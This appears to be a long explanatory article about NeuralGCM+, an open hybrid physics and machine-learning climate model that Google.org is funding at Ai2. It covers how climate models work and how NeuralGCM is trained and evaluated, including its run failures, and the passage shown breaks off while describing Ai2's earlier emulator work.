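# NeuralGCM+: Google's grant to Ai2 for an open climate model combining physics and AI

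## Google's grant to Ai2 and how climate models work

NeuralGCM+ is a planned open-source climate model that combines physical equations with a neural network. It is meant to simulate the atmosphere and the ocean together over decades. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, announced the project on 4 November 2026. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, is funding it for three years. Google Research is providing technical support, and Ai2 will extend NeuralGCM, the atmospheric model that Google Research built. Ai2 described the grant only as "multimillion-dollar", but *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) put it at about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud computing credits.

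Ai2's climate modelling group, led by Oliver Watt-Meyer, is responsible for joining NeuralGCM to a model of the ocean and sea ice, making the combined model respond correctly to a warming world, and releasing code and instructions that let outside researchers train and alter it. Ai2 has not yet released any version of NeuralGCM+, so all the evidence on how it might perform comes from earlier models.

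Bishop says the intended range is the next five to 50 years. Ai2 gives the example of how rainfall and water supply could change by mid-century in regions such as the southwestern United States. Google Research has been developing NeuralGCM for forecasts weeks to months ahead, such as whether a coming summer will be unusually warm or wet. The grant therefore extends the model to timescales that Google has mostly not worked on.

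Alex Diaz, head of applied science at Google.org, said Google chose Ai2 for its expertise in climate science and its commitment to open research, and that industries and communities need long-term projections to prepare for the future. Watt-Meyer said most of the progress in AI models of the Earth has been in forecasts of days to months, while communities also have to plan decades ahead. According to Ai2, conventional climate models need so much computing that scientists can run only a limited number of experiments, and a model that needs less would let them explore more possible futures. These are launch-day statements from a funder and its grantee, and Diaz did not explain why Google is funding this work rather than doing it in house. Infobae's *El MIT desarrolla una técnica que acelera los emuladores climáticos* (2026) supports the point about computing, reporting that a conventional model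 can take months on a supercomputer cluster to simulate a single future scenario.

### Ai2 and its funding

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, founded Ai2 in 2014, and the institute had about 200 staff in early 2026. Most outsiders know it for its open language models. Its climate work began in 2019 at Allen's company Vulcan. According to AGCI's *Christopher Bretherton*, a profile of the atmospheric scientist who helped lead the work, the project moved to Ai2 in September 2021 and continued in collaboration with the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, a US government climate modelling centre. The climate group has about ten people. Its best-known product is the Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), a neural network that imitates the atmosphere.

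Vulcan and later Allen's estate paid for most of Ai2's work. The main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. In March 2026, GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* cited people familiar with the matter who said the fund was replacing its general yearly support for Ai2 with grants for specific proposals. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building large open models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's mission had not changed and that the fund was still developing its broader strategies.

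Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left the same month. He wanted to work on AI at the largest scale, and the board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that a nonprofit could hardly afford that. Farhadi went to Microsoft with Ai2's chief operating officer and two senior researchers who had led work on language and image models. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, took over as interim chief executive.

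The climate group kept its leader through these changes, and the new direction probably helps the group. Hilf named climate as one of the practical problems Ai2 would keep working on, and Clark listed "AI for the planet" among his priorities in an interview Ai2 published in May. Ai2 had full funding for its 2026 programmes before Google's money arrived, so the grant matters mostly for later years, when the institute has to raise more of its funding project by project.

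The grant is small by Ai2's standards. Google is giving less than $2 million a year in cash, while GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF* describes a five-year award for open scientific AI models worth about $30 million a year. Google's grant is still a lot of money for a team of ten, and Ai2 plans to use it to hire. Google.org also runs a separate $36 million programme for AI in science. The "Allen Institute" in its list of recipients, *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with the power of AI*, is a different organisation, with a project on brain cells.

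### Weather forecasts and climate projections

A weather forecast starts from measurements of today's atmosphere and calculates how it will change. Small errors in the starting state grow, and after about two weeks they are too large for the forecast to be useful, so no model can predict the weather in Phoenix on 3 July 2050. A climate projection instead estimates the statistics of the weather, such as how much rain Phoenix gets in an average July of the 2040s and how often July has none. Bretherton, in *AI for Climate Modeling*, describes the climate in a physical model as the statistics of weather interacting with ocean, land and ice. By 2050, those statistics depend heavily on the carbon dioxide in the air and the heat stored in the ocean, and hardly at all on today's winds.

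A projection is also conditional on emissions following a certain path, and nobody knows which path they will follow. That makes it hard to check, and so does the wait. Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right and can test themselves again daily, but a projection for 2050 can't be checked until 2050. Modellers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They look at whether a model reproduces past decades, and they run out-of-sample tests, which put the model under conditions absent from its training data, such as warming the whole ocean surface by the same amount.

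The length of a climate run also causes trouble. A model that advances half an hour at a time takes 720 steps to reach day 15 and about 877,000 to cover 50 years, so a flaw too small to spoil the short run can ruin the long one. Suppose a model creates one watt of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface out of nothing. In ten days that warms the air by less than a tenth of a degree, which a forecaster would never notice. But a doubling of carbon dioxide traps only about four watts per square metre, so over decades the error would be a quarter as large as the effect the model is supposed to measure.

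### How a general circulation model works

A general circulation model (GCM) divides the atmosphere or the ocean into cells that cover the globe and lie in layers on top of one another. For each cell of air the computer stores a few numbers, such as temperature, wind, pressure and humidity. It calculates how each of them will change over the next few minutes, updates them all and starts again. If x stands for all the stored numbers and Δt for the time step, the simplest form of the calculation is

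x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt × [ D(x) + P(x, F) ]

where D is the dynamical core, P the parameterizations and F the outside influences on the climate.

The dynamical core solves the equations for the large-scale movement of air and heat. Where one cell has higher pressure than the next, air accelerates toward the lower pressure, the Earth's rotation deflects it, and the wind carries heat and moisture into neighbouring cells. The equations apply Newton's laws and the conservation of mass and energy to a thin layer of gas on a spinning sphere. Hardly anyone disputes them, though modellers disagree about the best way to solve them.

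Parameterizations cover what the grid is too coarse to show. A cell 100 kilometres wide, a common size in climate models, has room for many separate clouds, and the computer stores only one humidity for all of it. Clouds form when the relative humidity reaches 100%, but a cell with an average of 95% will have some patches above that mark and others below. A classic formula by the Swedish meteorologist Hilding Sundqvist estimates the cloudy share C of the cell from the average humidity H and a threshold H₀ at which the first clouds appear:

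C = 1 − √[ (1 − H) / (1 − H₀) ]

With H at 95%, clouds fill half the cell if the threshold is 80%, but only 29% if it is 90%. Clouds reflect sunlight, so the threshold affects the temperature of the whole planet. No law of physics determines its value, so modellers adjust it until the results look like the real atmosphere.

Such approximations can introduce errors and biases into a model, according to *Dmitrii Kochkov* (Thompson, 2026), a profile of one of NeuralGCM's developers. Rain is particularly prone to these problems. *NeuralGCM harnesses AI to better simulate long-range global precipitation* (Yuval, 2026) notes that where, when and how much rain falls depends on a series of events that are usually too small for the grid.

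The obvious remedy is a finer grid, but that requires far more computation. Shrinking the cells from 100 kilometres to 5 kilometres across multiplies their number by 400. The time step also has to shrink about twentyfold, because air should not cross much more than one cell per step. Together, these changes require about 8,000 times as much computation, even without adding more layers. Models with cells under 5 kilometres already show airflow around mountain peaks and inside thunderstorms, but according to Ai2's *Climate modeling*, they require too much computation to run for more than a few years of simulated time.

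### Reanalysis and runs with a prescribed ocean

Tuning and machine learning both need a record of past weather without gaps, which instruments do not provide. A reanalysis fills the gaps by fitting a physical model to the available observations. The reanalysis that most AI models learn from is ERA5, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces. It gives hourly values back to 1940 on a grid of about 31 kilometres.

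ERA5 includes temperatures for places where nobody measured them, such as a patch of the South Pacific at noon one day in 1985, with no ship or weather balloon within a thousand kilometres. ECMWF's model produces an estimate by carrying forward the one from a few hours earlier, and satellite data are used to correct it where possible. This works well for temperature and wind but less well for rain, because the rain in ERA5 comes largely from the model's own parameterizations. Google therefore trained a later version of NeuralGCM on satellite measurements of rain, as Infobae's *Así está Google revolucionando la simulación de precipitaciones* (2026) reports.

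A model of the atmosphere alone also needs ocean temperatures, because the sea heats and moistens the air above it. The modeller supplies a file of sea surface temperatures (SSTs), which the simulated air cannot change. In an AMIP run, the file holds the observed SSTs and sea ice of past decades. AMIP is named after the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which began comparing models this way around 1990. For late 1997, for example, the file contains the unusually warm water that a strong El Niño spread across the eastern Pacific. The model has to produce the consequences, such as floods in Peru and drought in Indonesia.

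Much of the evidence on AI climate models comes from runs like this, and it is weaker than it looks. Oceans cover about 70% of the globe, and observed SSTs already contain the warming of recent decades, so a model can reproduce the rise in global temperature without including carbon dioxide. Prescribing SSTs also hides energy errors, because the water stays at its recorded temperature however much heat the model adds or removes. AMIP runs are still useful for comparing atmosphere models, and Ai2 now leads a similar comparison for AI models. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026) lists Google Research and NVIDIA among the participants.

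### Coupled models, forcings and ensembles

In a coupled model, the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice affect one another by exchanging heat, water and momentum. ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026) describes some of these links: the temperature of the sea surface and its currents affect the air above, winds raise waves, and sea ice controls how much heat and moisture pass between water and air. El Niño shows what coupling adds. In an AMIP run, it is already present in the recorded sea surface temperatures given to the model. In a coupled model, it has to develop within the simulation, when weak trade winds let warm water spread east and the warm water weakens the winds further. The model should produce El Niños of about the right size and about as often as in the real Pacific, but it isn't expected to produce one in a particular year, such as 1997. Because recorded temperatures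 don't constrain the model, small errors can make its climate drift slowly away from the real one.

Climate scientists call an outside influence on this system a forcing. Carbon dioxide is the best known. Others include changes in sunlight and aerosols, which are fine particles in the air. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, its particles reflected enough sunlight to cool the planet by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Modellers still use the eruption to check whether a model responds by the right amount.

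A forcing of that size is easy to see, but a slow trend in one region's rainfall is much harder to tell from chance, since several dry years in a row can happen without any outside cause. Researchers therefore run an ensemble, a set of simulations that differ slightly in their starting state or random input. The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado ran one model about 40 times with the same forcings, but with starting air temperatures that differed by about a hundred-trillionth of a degree. The weather in the runs soon had nothing in common. The average of the runs shows the effect of the forcings, and the spread between them shows how much the results can vary by chance. An ensemble of 40 takes 40 times as much computing as a single run, so a model that needs less computing would be especially useful here.

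Ensembles of one model cannot reveal errors in the model itself, so scientists also compare models from different institutions. The main comparison is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which supplies most of the projections in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, according to Caltech's *Chris Bretherton*. In one CMIP experiment, every group abruptly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its model and runs it for 150 years. Researchers use the results to estimate how far each model would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. In CMIP6, the last completed phase, the estimates ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees Celsius. The models solve much the same equations of motion, and much of their disagreement comes from how they parameterize clouds. The projections agree that more greenhouse gas makes the world warmer everywhere,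 and most of all over land and at high latitudes, as Ai2 points out, but they are much less certain about extreme rainfall.

### Emulators and hybrid models

Machine learning can replace either the whole of this calculation or only the doubtful part. An emulator, such as ACE, replaces D and P together. Developers train a neural network on long series of atmospheric states, from a conventional model or from ERA5, until it can turn each state into the next. A hybrid model, such as NeuralGCM, keeps the equations of the dynamical core and learns the parameterizations from data. Supporters of the hybrid argue that the laws of motion will still hold in a warmer world, while patterns in past weather may not. Ai2 also thinks that a network has a simpler problem to learn if it deals only with local processes in vertical slices of the atmosphere. The hybrid's weakness is that it still learns from the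 past how clouds and rain behave, which is where the CMIP models disagree so much. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, a blog post that followed a workshop at Ai2, wrote that emulators learn correlations and not physics, and that they are not yet real climate models because they have no sensitivity to carbon dioxide. He found hybrid models still mostly experimental and slower to advance than people had hoped, partly because the learned components sometimes become unstable or return nonsense. Ai2 says that the hybrid design "may help" with future climates, and it lists reliable projections among the things it has yet to demonstrate.

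## How NeuralGCM combines equations with a neural network

Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), most of whom worked at Google, introduced NeuralGCM in a preprint, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*. They published a revised version in *Nature* under the same title (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024). The main results were the same, but they added a warning to the abstract that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. Part of Ai2's job is to remove that limitation, which comes largely from what NeuralGCM learns from data instead of calculating.

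### The equation and its seven variables

In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024) write the model as a rate of change:

dx/dt = Φ(x) + Ψ(x)

Here x is the state of the atmosphere, Φ is the dynamical core and Ψ is a neural network that replaces the parameterizations. Suppose the core calculates that the wind is cooling a cell by 0.3 °C an hour, and the network estimates that condensing water vapour is warming it by 0.1 °C an hour. The model adds the two, so the cell cools by 0.2 °C an hour.

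The model's state consists of seven variables. Two of them are vorticity, which measures how fast the air is rotating about a vertical axis, and divergence, which measures how fast it is spreading out horizontally. The model can calculate the wind from these two. The other five are temperature, surface pressure, water vapour, and the liquid water and ice in clouds. Surface pressure has one value for each column of air, and the other variables have a value in each of 32 layers.

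The team built versions with grid spacings of 2.8°, 1.4° and 0.7°, or roughly 280, 140 and 70 kilometres. The coarsest grid has 8,192 columns, and that version describes the whole atmosphere with about 1.6 million numbers. The layers follow the ground because each boundary lies at a fixed fraction of the surface pressure. The boundary at half the surface pressure is at about 500 hectopascals over the sea but nearer 300 over Tibet.

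The core solves the standard equations for large-scale air movement, using the common simplifying assumption that the pressure at any height equals the weight of the air above. This works for large weather systems but not inside a thunderstorm, where air accelerates upward. The core also carries water vapour and cloud along with the wind. The network handles everything else, including cloud formation, rain, small-scale turbulence and radiation. Carbon dioxide warms the planet through its effect on radiation, so the core's equations don't include the greenhouse effect.

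### From encoder to decoder

A run starts from an ERA5 snapshot, which describes the atmosphere at fixed pressures. NeuralGCM's encoder converts the snapshot to the model's own layers. It calculates the surface pressure from the height of the ground, interpolates the other variables and adds a small correction from a neural network. Interpolation alone would leave the starting state slightly out of balance, which would set off fast waves that contaminate the forecast. The learned correction removes most of these waves.

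On the coarse grid, the model advances 12 minutes at a time. In each step, a solver adds the rates of change from the core and the network and moves the state forward. Running the network takes about one and a half times as much computation as a step of the core, so the model runs it once an hour and uses the result for five steps. For the terms that produce the fastest waves, the solver calculates values for the end of the step instead of extrapolating from the start, which allows longer steps. A filter then smooths out the smallest ripples before the next step, as in many conventional models.

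When the user wants output, a decoder converts the state back to ERA5's pressure levels, again with a learned correction. The decoded output does not feed back into the run. Simulating forty years of weather takes about 1.75 million steps on the coarse grid. Finer grids need shorter steps, six minutes at 1.4° and under four minutes at 0.7°.

### A network for a single column

The network receives one column of air at a time and returns rates of change for the wind, temperature and water in each layer of the column. Conventional parameterizations work the same way. The core already moves air, heat and water sideways between columns, and much of the remaining activity is vertical, such as sunlight passing through cloud or rain falling to the ground.

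NeuralGCM applies a network with the same weights to every column, so a single snapshot of the globe provides thousands of training examples. Because the network processes each column separately, it can't learn direct links between distant places. A network that took in the whole globe at once could learn that warm water off Peru goes with drought in Indonesia, and predict the drought without simulating the winds that connect them. In NeuralGCM, that connection has to arise through the core.

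Kochkov and colleagues expected the local design to cope better with unfamiliar conditions. There is a reasonable case for this, since a column over Spain in a warmer world might resemble one over Morocco today, and the training data contain many of those. But the argument doesn't apply to the hottest and most humid columns on Earth, which would reach conditions that no column had during the training period.

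The columns are not fully separate, because the network's inputs include horizontal gradients, which show how temperature, wind and other variables change toward the neighbouring columns. Each grid point also has its own list of 8 or 32 numbers, which training adjusts freely. These numbers are meant to capture fixed features of a place, such as mountains too small for the grid, but they could also encode something about its present climate, which would be a poor guide after decades of warming.

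Besides the state of the column, the network receives the incoming sunlight, the latitude, the height and slope of the ground, whether the surface is land or sea, the sea surface temperature and the sea ice. In a weather forecast, the model holds the last two at their values from the day before the forecast starts, while in a climate run it uses their historical values, as in any AMIP run.

The list does not include carbon dioxide or aerosols. Given the same sea surface temperatures, NeuralGCM produces the same climate whether the air is meant to contain 350 or 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The gas still affected the training data, since its concentration rose by about a fifth between 1979 and 2017, but the network cannot separate its effect from everything else that changed. Kochkov and colleagues wrote that they would have to reformulate the model to include greenhouse gases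 and aerosols, and to connect it to an ocean and a land surface.

The missing land surface could matter for Ai2's example of water supply in the southwestern United States. Over land, the network gets either a fixed learned description of the surface or one based on the temperature and humidity of the lowest layer of air. The inputs don't include soil moisture, so a dry spring in the model can't make the next summer hotter by drying out the soil.

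It is also hard to tell what the network has learned. It returns one total for each variable, so researchers can't tell how much of the heating in a layer came from sunlight and how much from condensation. Kochkov and colleagues found plausible patterns in the totals. Near the ground, the network warms the land by day and cools it at night, and it slows the wind much as friction would. But it also learns to correct the core's numerical errors, and those corrections are mixed in with the physics. Its output can also be physically impossible. The 2023 preprint reports that the amount of cloud water or ice in a cell fell slightly below zero in some forecasts.

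### Training through the solver

No instrument records the values this network is supposed to calculate, such as how much clouds heat each layer of a 280-kilometre column over an hour. Earlier hybrid projects mostly took such values from very detailed simulations, according to Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2026), in *Neural general circulation models for modeling precipitation*. These projects trained a network to reproduce the values and then inserted it into an existing GCM. Researchers call this offline training because the network never interacts with the dynamical core while it is learning.

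During offline training, the network always receives correct inputs. Inside the GCM, its small errors change the wind and temperature, the core carries those changes into neighbouring cells, and the network then receives inputs that its own errors have altered. These may be unlike anything in its training data, so the next errors can be larger. Some hybrids became unstable this way, and others drifted to an unrealistic climate. In a model that Anna Kwa of Ai2 and colleagues described in 2023, the air dried out rapidly. Many projects avoided some of the difficulty by simulating a planet covered entirely by ocean.

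NeuralGCM's developers instead trained the network inside the running model, a method called online training. They started from an ERA5 snapshot, ran the core and the network together for hours or days, and compared the result with ERA5 data for that time. They then adjusted the network's weights to reduce the difference. They didn't need target values for the network's own output, because they judged it only by the forecast it helped produce.

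To know which way to adjust the weights, the computer needs the derivative of the final error L with respect to the weights θ. For a run of N steps, the chain rule gives

dL/dθ = Σₙ (∂L/∂x_N) · (∂x_N/∂xₙ) · (∂xₙ/∂θ)

where the sum goes over every step n. The last factor is the direct effect of the weights on the state at step n. The middle factor is the effect of that state on the final one, after the core has moved it around for the rest of the run. The computer can only calculate the middle factor if it can differentiate the core.

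Few conventional climate models allow this, so the Google team used a core written in JAX, a programming library that computes derivatives automatically. NeuralGCM came to about 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 377,000 for the atmospheric model of the US weather agency NOAA.

Training on longer runs pushes the network much harder to remove small errors that always go in the same direction. If the network makes a column 0.01 °C too warm every hour and nothing counteracts the error, the column is 0.72 °C too warm after 72 hours. A loss based on the squared error is then about 5,000 times as large as it was after one hour.

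The team started with forecasts of 6 or 12 hours and lengthened them as the model improved, because an untrained network soon produces nonsense in a long run and there is little to learn from that. Only the ensemble version was trained on forecasts of up to five days, although NeuralGCM as a whole is often described that way. The 2.8° and 1.4° versions behind the first climate results stopped at three days, and the 0.7° version stopped at two and a half.

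Kochkov and colleagues also tested training on shorter forecasts. A model trained only on forecasts of up to 12 hours was less accurate and much less stable, and its errors rose sharply after about 13 days. Another model, trained on one-hour forecasts, broke down within a few days. At 2.8° resolution, a one-hour forecast takes only one call to the network, so this is about as close as the design comes to offline training. The result suggests that putting the network inside the solver helps only if the two run together for long enough during training.

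### Three losses and a score for ensembles

Measuring a forecast's error by averaging the squared difference at each point penalizes a misplaced storm twice. If a model forecasts a storm 200 kilometres too far east, the measure counts an error where the storm should have been and another where the model put it. A forecast with no storm at all is penalized only once. Networks trained on this measure therefore produce blurry weather, and a long simulation that starts from blurry weather is unlikely to stay realistic.

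The deterministic versions of NeuralGCM, which give one forecast for each starting state, therefore use three kinds of loss:

- The accuracy loss is a squared error that ignores fine detail when the forecast is too far ahead to get it right. The team set the cut-off by measuring how quickly ECMWF's forecasts lose track of features of each size.
- The sharpness loss compares how much variation the forecast and ERA5 contain at each length scale, wherever it occurs. A misplaced storm costs nothing here, but a missing one does.
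- The bias loss averages the errors over many forecasts before squaring them, so that errors in opposite directions cancel and persistent ones remain.

One model can be more accurate than another and still be more biased. Suppose model A is 2 °C too warm one day and 2 °C too cold the next, while model B is 1 °C too warm on both days. Model B has the smaller average squared error, 1 against 4, but model A has no bias, which may be more useful for a climate run.

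Training minimizes a weighted sum,

L = 20A + A′ + 0.1(S + S′) + 2B

where A is the accuracy loss, S the sharpness loss and B the bias loss. The plain letters A and S stand for losses on ERA5's pressure levels and the primed ones for losses on the model's own layers. The team chose the weights by trial. Sharpness and bias add little to the total, but they did make the forecasts sharper.

When Kochkov and colleagues trained a model with an ordinary squared error instead, its forecasts scored several percent better on that measure, but they lost more and more fine detail as the run went on. The team chose the training method with the worse score because it wanted a model that could keep running.

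The ensemble version needs another kind of score, because it is supposed to produce a range of possible outcomes. It gets its variety from random patterns that the model feeds into the encoder and the network, on scales that training can adjust. To judge the results, the team used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If U and U′ are two independent forecasts and V is what happened, the score is

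CRPS = E|U − V| − ½ E|U − U′|

where E means the average and lower is better. The left-hand term rewards forecasts close to the truth, and the term after the minus sign rewards forecasts that differ from each other.

NeuralGCM trains on two forecasts at a time. The score is their average error minus half the difference between them, which is zero when the truth lies between the forecasts and otherwise equals the distance from the truth to the nearer one. For example, if the true temperature is 20 °C, forecasts of 18 and 22 have an average error of 2 and half their difference is also 2, so the score is zero. Forecasts of 21 and 25 score 3 − 2 = 1. Making the forecasts wildly different doesn't help, because both will often land far from the truth on the same side. Over many cases, the model scores best when the spread of its forecasts matches the real uncertainty.

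### Weather forecasts in 2020

The team tested the model on 732 forecasts that started at noon and midnight throughout 2020, a year excluded from the training data. Over the first one to three days, the 0.7° version and GraphCast, an emulator from Google DeepMind, had the smallest errors, ahead of ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. NeuralGCM did this with a grid nearly three times as coarse as GraphCast's.

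At 1.4° resolution, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM had lower errors than ECMWF's ensemble for almost all variables, heights and forecast lengths up to 15 days, and the spread of its forecasts roughly matched the size of its errors. ECMWF's ensemble was better at the very start of the forecast, when the errors of both are small. As far as Kochkov and colleagues knew, NeuralGCM was the first model based on machine learning to make accurate ensemble forecasts, with a better CRPS than the leading physics-based models.

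Some tests checked whether the forecast weather was physically consistent. Away from the tropics, the wind several kilometres up blows nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure, because the pressure force and the effect of the Earth's rotation almost balance. NeuralGCM kept this balance better than GraphCast, whose error grew with the length of the forecast. NeuralGCM's maps were also sharper than those of GraphCast and Pangu, an emulator from Huawei. ECMWF's physics-based forecast was sharper than all three and kept the wind balance slightly better than NeuralGCM.

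To find out how much the equations contribute, Kochkov and colleagues trained a version of the 2.8° model without its dynamical core. It did worse, but this was not a fair test of machine learning in general, since a network that handles one column at a time cannot easily learn how air moves between columns. More surprisingly, the core did not reduce the amount of training data the model needed, even though it supplies the laws of motion. Both versions improved at about the same rate as the team added years of data, and the hybrid gained nothing from going back more than 21 years.

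The team also checked whether forecasts get worse for years further from the training period. It trained NeuralGCM and GraphCast on data up to 2017 and tested them on 2018 to 2022. GraphCast's errors tended to rise from year to year, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. In a harder test, the team trained a 2.8° version only on data from before the early 2000s and tested it on the following two decades. Its forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed accurate, but its four-day forecasts of temperature and humidity became noticeably less accurate. The world warmed by about half a degree over that period, much less than many projections for this century.

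### The first climate runs

For longer simulations, the team used deterministic versions on the coarser grids. Training these took little enough compute that the team could try many and look for stable ones. All the runs used historical sea surface temperatures and sea ice.

The 1.4° version ran for two years from each of 37 starting dates, spaced ten days apart in 2019, and 35 of the runs reached the end. Their average global temperature followed ERA5 through the seasons of 2020 with a typical error of 0.16 °C. Assuming that 2020 would match the average of 1990 to 2019 gave an error of 0.45 °C, though part of NeuralGCM's advantage must come from being given that year's sea temperatures.

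One of these simulations was compared with X-SHiELD, a model from the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory with cells small enough to simulate large storm clouds directly. NeuralGCM's error in the amount of water vapour in the air was 1.09 millimetres, compared with 1.74 for X-SHiELD. NeuralGCM also produced 83 tropical cyclones in the year, close to the 86 in ERA5, while X-SHiELD produced 40. NeuralGCM's count is striking because the model used a 140-kilometre grid and the developers had not trained it to produce cyclones over a season.

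The comparison with X-SHiELD is less convincing than the one with ERA5. The program that counts cyclones gives very different totals at different resolutions, so Kochkov and colleagues converted all the data to NeuralGCM's grid and adjusted the program's settings until it found the same storms in the converted ERA5 data as in the original. They did not make this adjustment for X-SHiELD, and some of its storms may have become too faint to count after the conversion. Only one year of one X-SHiELD run was available. A free-running model is also not expected to match the storms of a particular year, so 83 against 86 shows little more than a realistic frequency.

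The 2.8° version was started from 37 dates in 1980 to simulate 40 years each time, and 22 of the runs finished. All 22 reproduced the warming in ERA5. As with any AMIP run, this is little evidence of how the model responds to carbon dioxide.

Kochkov and colleagues compared NeuralGCM with 22 CMIP6 models that also used prescribed sea surface temperatures, looking at errors across the globe in average temperature about 1.5 kilometres above sea level between 1981 and 2014. Every completed NeuralGCM run had a smaller error than the CMIP6 models, even after the team corrected each CMIP6 model for being too warm or too cold overall. NeuralGCM also came closer to the observed warming high above the tropics, which conventional models tend to exaggerate, but its runs differed from each other more than the CMIP6 models did.

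There is reason to discount this result somewhat, because NeuralGCM was trained on ERA5, the test measured distance from ERA5, and the years 1981 to 2014 all fall within the training period. CMIP6 modellers also tune their models to the past, but not by fitting millions of weights to one dataset. But the network trained only on forecasts of up to three days, so it could not directly memorize the average climate of a 34-year period, and an error that built up over months would have appeared in the long runs.

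Climate modellers have long disagreed about whether a model that gets short-term weather right will also get the climate right. Kochkov and colleagues consider their results strong evidence that it can. But they expect some slow processes to need a different kind of training. Their example is cloud feedback, in which clouds change as the world warms and then increase or reduce the warming. Over three days, a small heating error like the earlier one-watt example would hardly show, even with a loss designed to find bias. Their runs with an artificially warmed ocean gave some support to this worry, since the results went wrong when the warming was large.

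### Runs that break down

A failed run can look normal until shortly before the end. In one run at 1.4°, the temperature map was realistic on day 388. A day later, a patch of air near the surface of the southern Indian Ocean was warming and cooling far too fast, and by day 392 the disturbance had spread across that ocean. A failure at 0.7° developed more slowly. Unrealistic ripples appeared near the ground and in the stratosphere on day 139 and had spread through the tropics by day 155.

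The 40-year runs allow a rough estimate of how often this would happen over the period that NeuralGCM+ is meant to cover. If the chance of failure is the same every year, the yearly survival rate s satisfies

s⁴⁰ = 22/37

so s is about 0.987, and 1.3% of runs fail each year. The chance of lasting 50 years is then s⁵⁰, or 52%. With only 37 runs to go on, the true figure for this version could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%. To finish with an ensemble of 40 complete runs, a researcher would have to start about 77.

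The wasted computing is probably the smaller problem, since the model takes little computing power to run. If failures tend to begin in certain kinds of weather, the completed runs will contain too little of that weather, and their statistics will be wrong in a way that is hard to detect.

The developers later traced part of the trouble to surface pressure. Surface pressure comes from the weight of the air above, and the atmosphere hardly gains or loses any air, so the global average should stay almost constant. In NeuralGCM, that average drifted. The likely cause was the model's physical half, the dynamical core. According to the project's documentation page *Checkpoint modifications*, the core drifts in the same way when it runs over realistic mountains without the neural network.

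A small addition to the code corrects this by resetting the global average pressure after each step. (Strictly, it resets the average of the logarithm of pressure, which is the form the core uses.) In a 30-day demonstration, the average drifted by about 0.01% without the fix and by less than 0.001% with it. According to the documentation, the fix makes long runs more stable, but the team has not tested the modified models extensively.

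Better evidence comes from the version that Google trained on satellite measurements of rain. It includes the pressure fix, and all 37 of its 20-year runs finished. In a larger set of 22-year runs, 731 out of 732 finished. A related version, which predicts evaporation and calculates rainfall from it, was nearly as reliable. The last column of the table gives the result of the same calculation as above for each set of runs.

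| Version | Length of runs | Runs that finished | Chance of lasting 50 years if the failure rate is constant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4°, deterministic | 2 years | 35 of 37 | 25% | Kochkov and colleagues |
| 2.8°, deterministic | 40 years | 22 of 37 | 52% | Kochkov and colleagues |
| 2.8°, evaporation | 20 years | 36 of 37 | 93% | Yuval and colleagues |
| 2.8°, rain | 22 years | 731 of 732 | 99.7% | Yuval and colleagues |

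The percentages for the newer versions hold only if nothing goes wrong after year 22, and a slow drift could easily cause problems later. The longest runs of the rain version so far are three 36-year runs that Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. These runs used historical sea surface temperatures and also kept the average pressure fixed.

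It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the pressure fix, because the developers changed several things at once and did not report the separate effect of each. They also let the network adjust the surface pressure and stopped feeding random patterns into the encoder, as Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024) explain in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, an earlier version of the rain study.

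Stability also depended partly on luck. Training begins from random weights, and models that differed only in those weights stayed stable for very different lengths of time. Yuval and colleagues acknowledge that they had to train about 50 to 100 models to get one that was reliably stable, though they were still improving the design along the way. They think anyone repeating the work would probably still need to train tens of models. Teams building offline hybrids had a similar problem and tested around a hundred networks inside a GCM. If NeuralGCM+ inherits this problem, an outside researcher who changes one part of the model and retrains it could face the same search.

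Even in runs that finished, the rain version's global average temperature about 1.5 kilometres up was off by roughly 0.5 °C, which is less than in some conventional models. A bigger problem was that its runs differed from each other in global temperature much more than a physics-based model's runs did, although they all used the same ocean conditions. Because of that spread, detecting a small effect of a forcing would require a larger ensemble.

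*Pre-trained model checkpoints*, the project's guide to NeuralGCM's released versions, recommends running the 1.4° ensemble version for no more than about six months and the 1.4° deterministic version for no more than about two years, unless the user adds the pressure fix. The rain and evaporation versions are reliable for 20 years, on the coarsest grid and with sea surface temperatures supplied from outside.

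## Ai2's climate emulators and the problem of carbon dioxide

Ai2 worked on hybrid models before NeuralGCM+. Its climate group started by using machine learning to correct a conventional model, then switched to emulators in 2023. Its work on emulators shows how hard it is to learn the effect of carbon dioxide from data, a problem that NeuralGCM+ will also have to solve.

### From corrections to a full emulator

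Kwa, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model*, tried to make a coarse model with 200-kilometre cells behave like X-SHiELD, which has 3-kilometre cells. They ran the coarse model for a year while steadily pulling its temperature, humidity and wind toward X-SHiELD's values. For a variable a, the pull was

−(a − a_fine) / τ

where a_fine is X-SHiELD's value and τ is three hours. If a cell was 0.3 °C too warm, for example, the pull cooled it by 0.1 °C an hour. A neural network then learned to predict the pull on temperature and humidity from the state of the column, so that it could correct the coarse model when there was no X-SHiELD run to follow.

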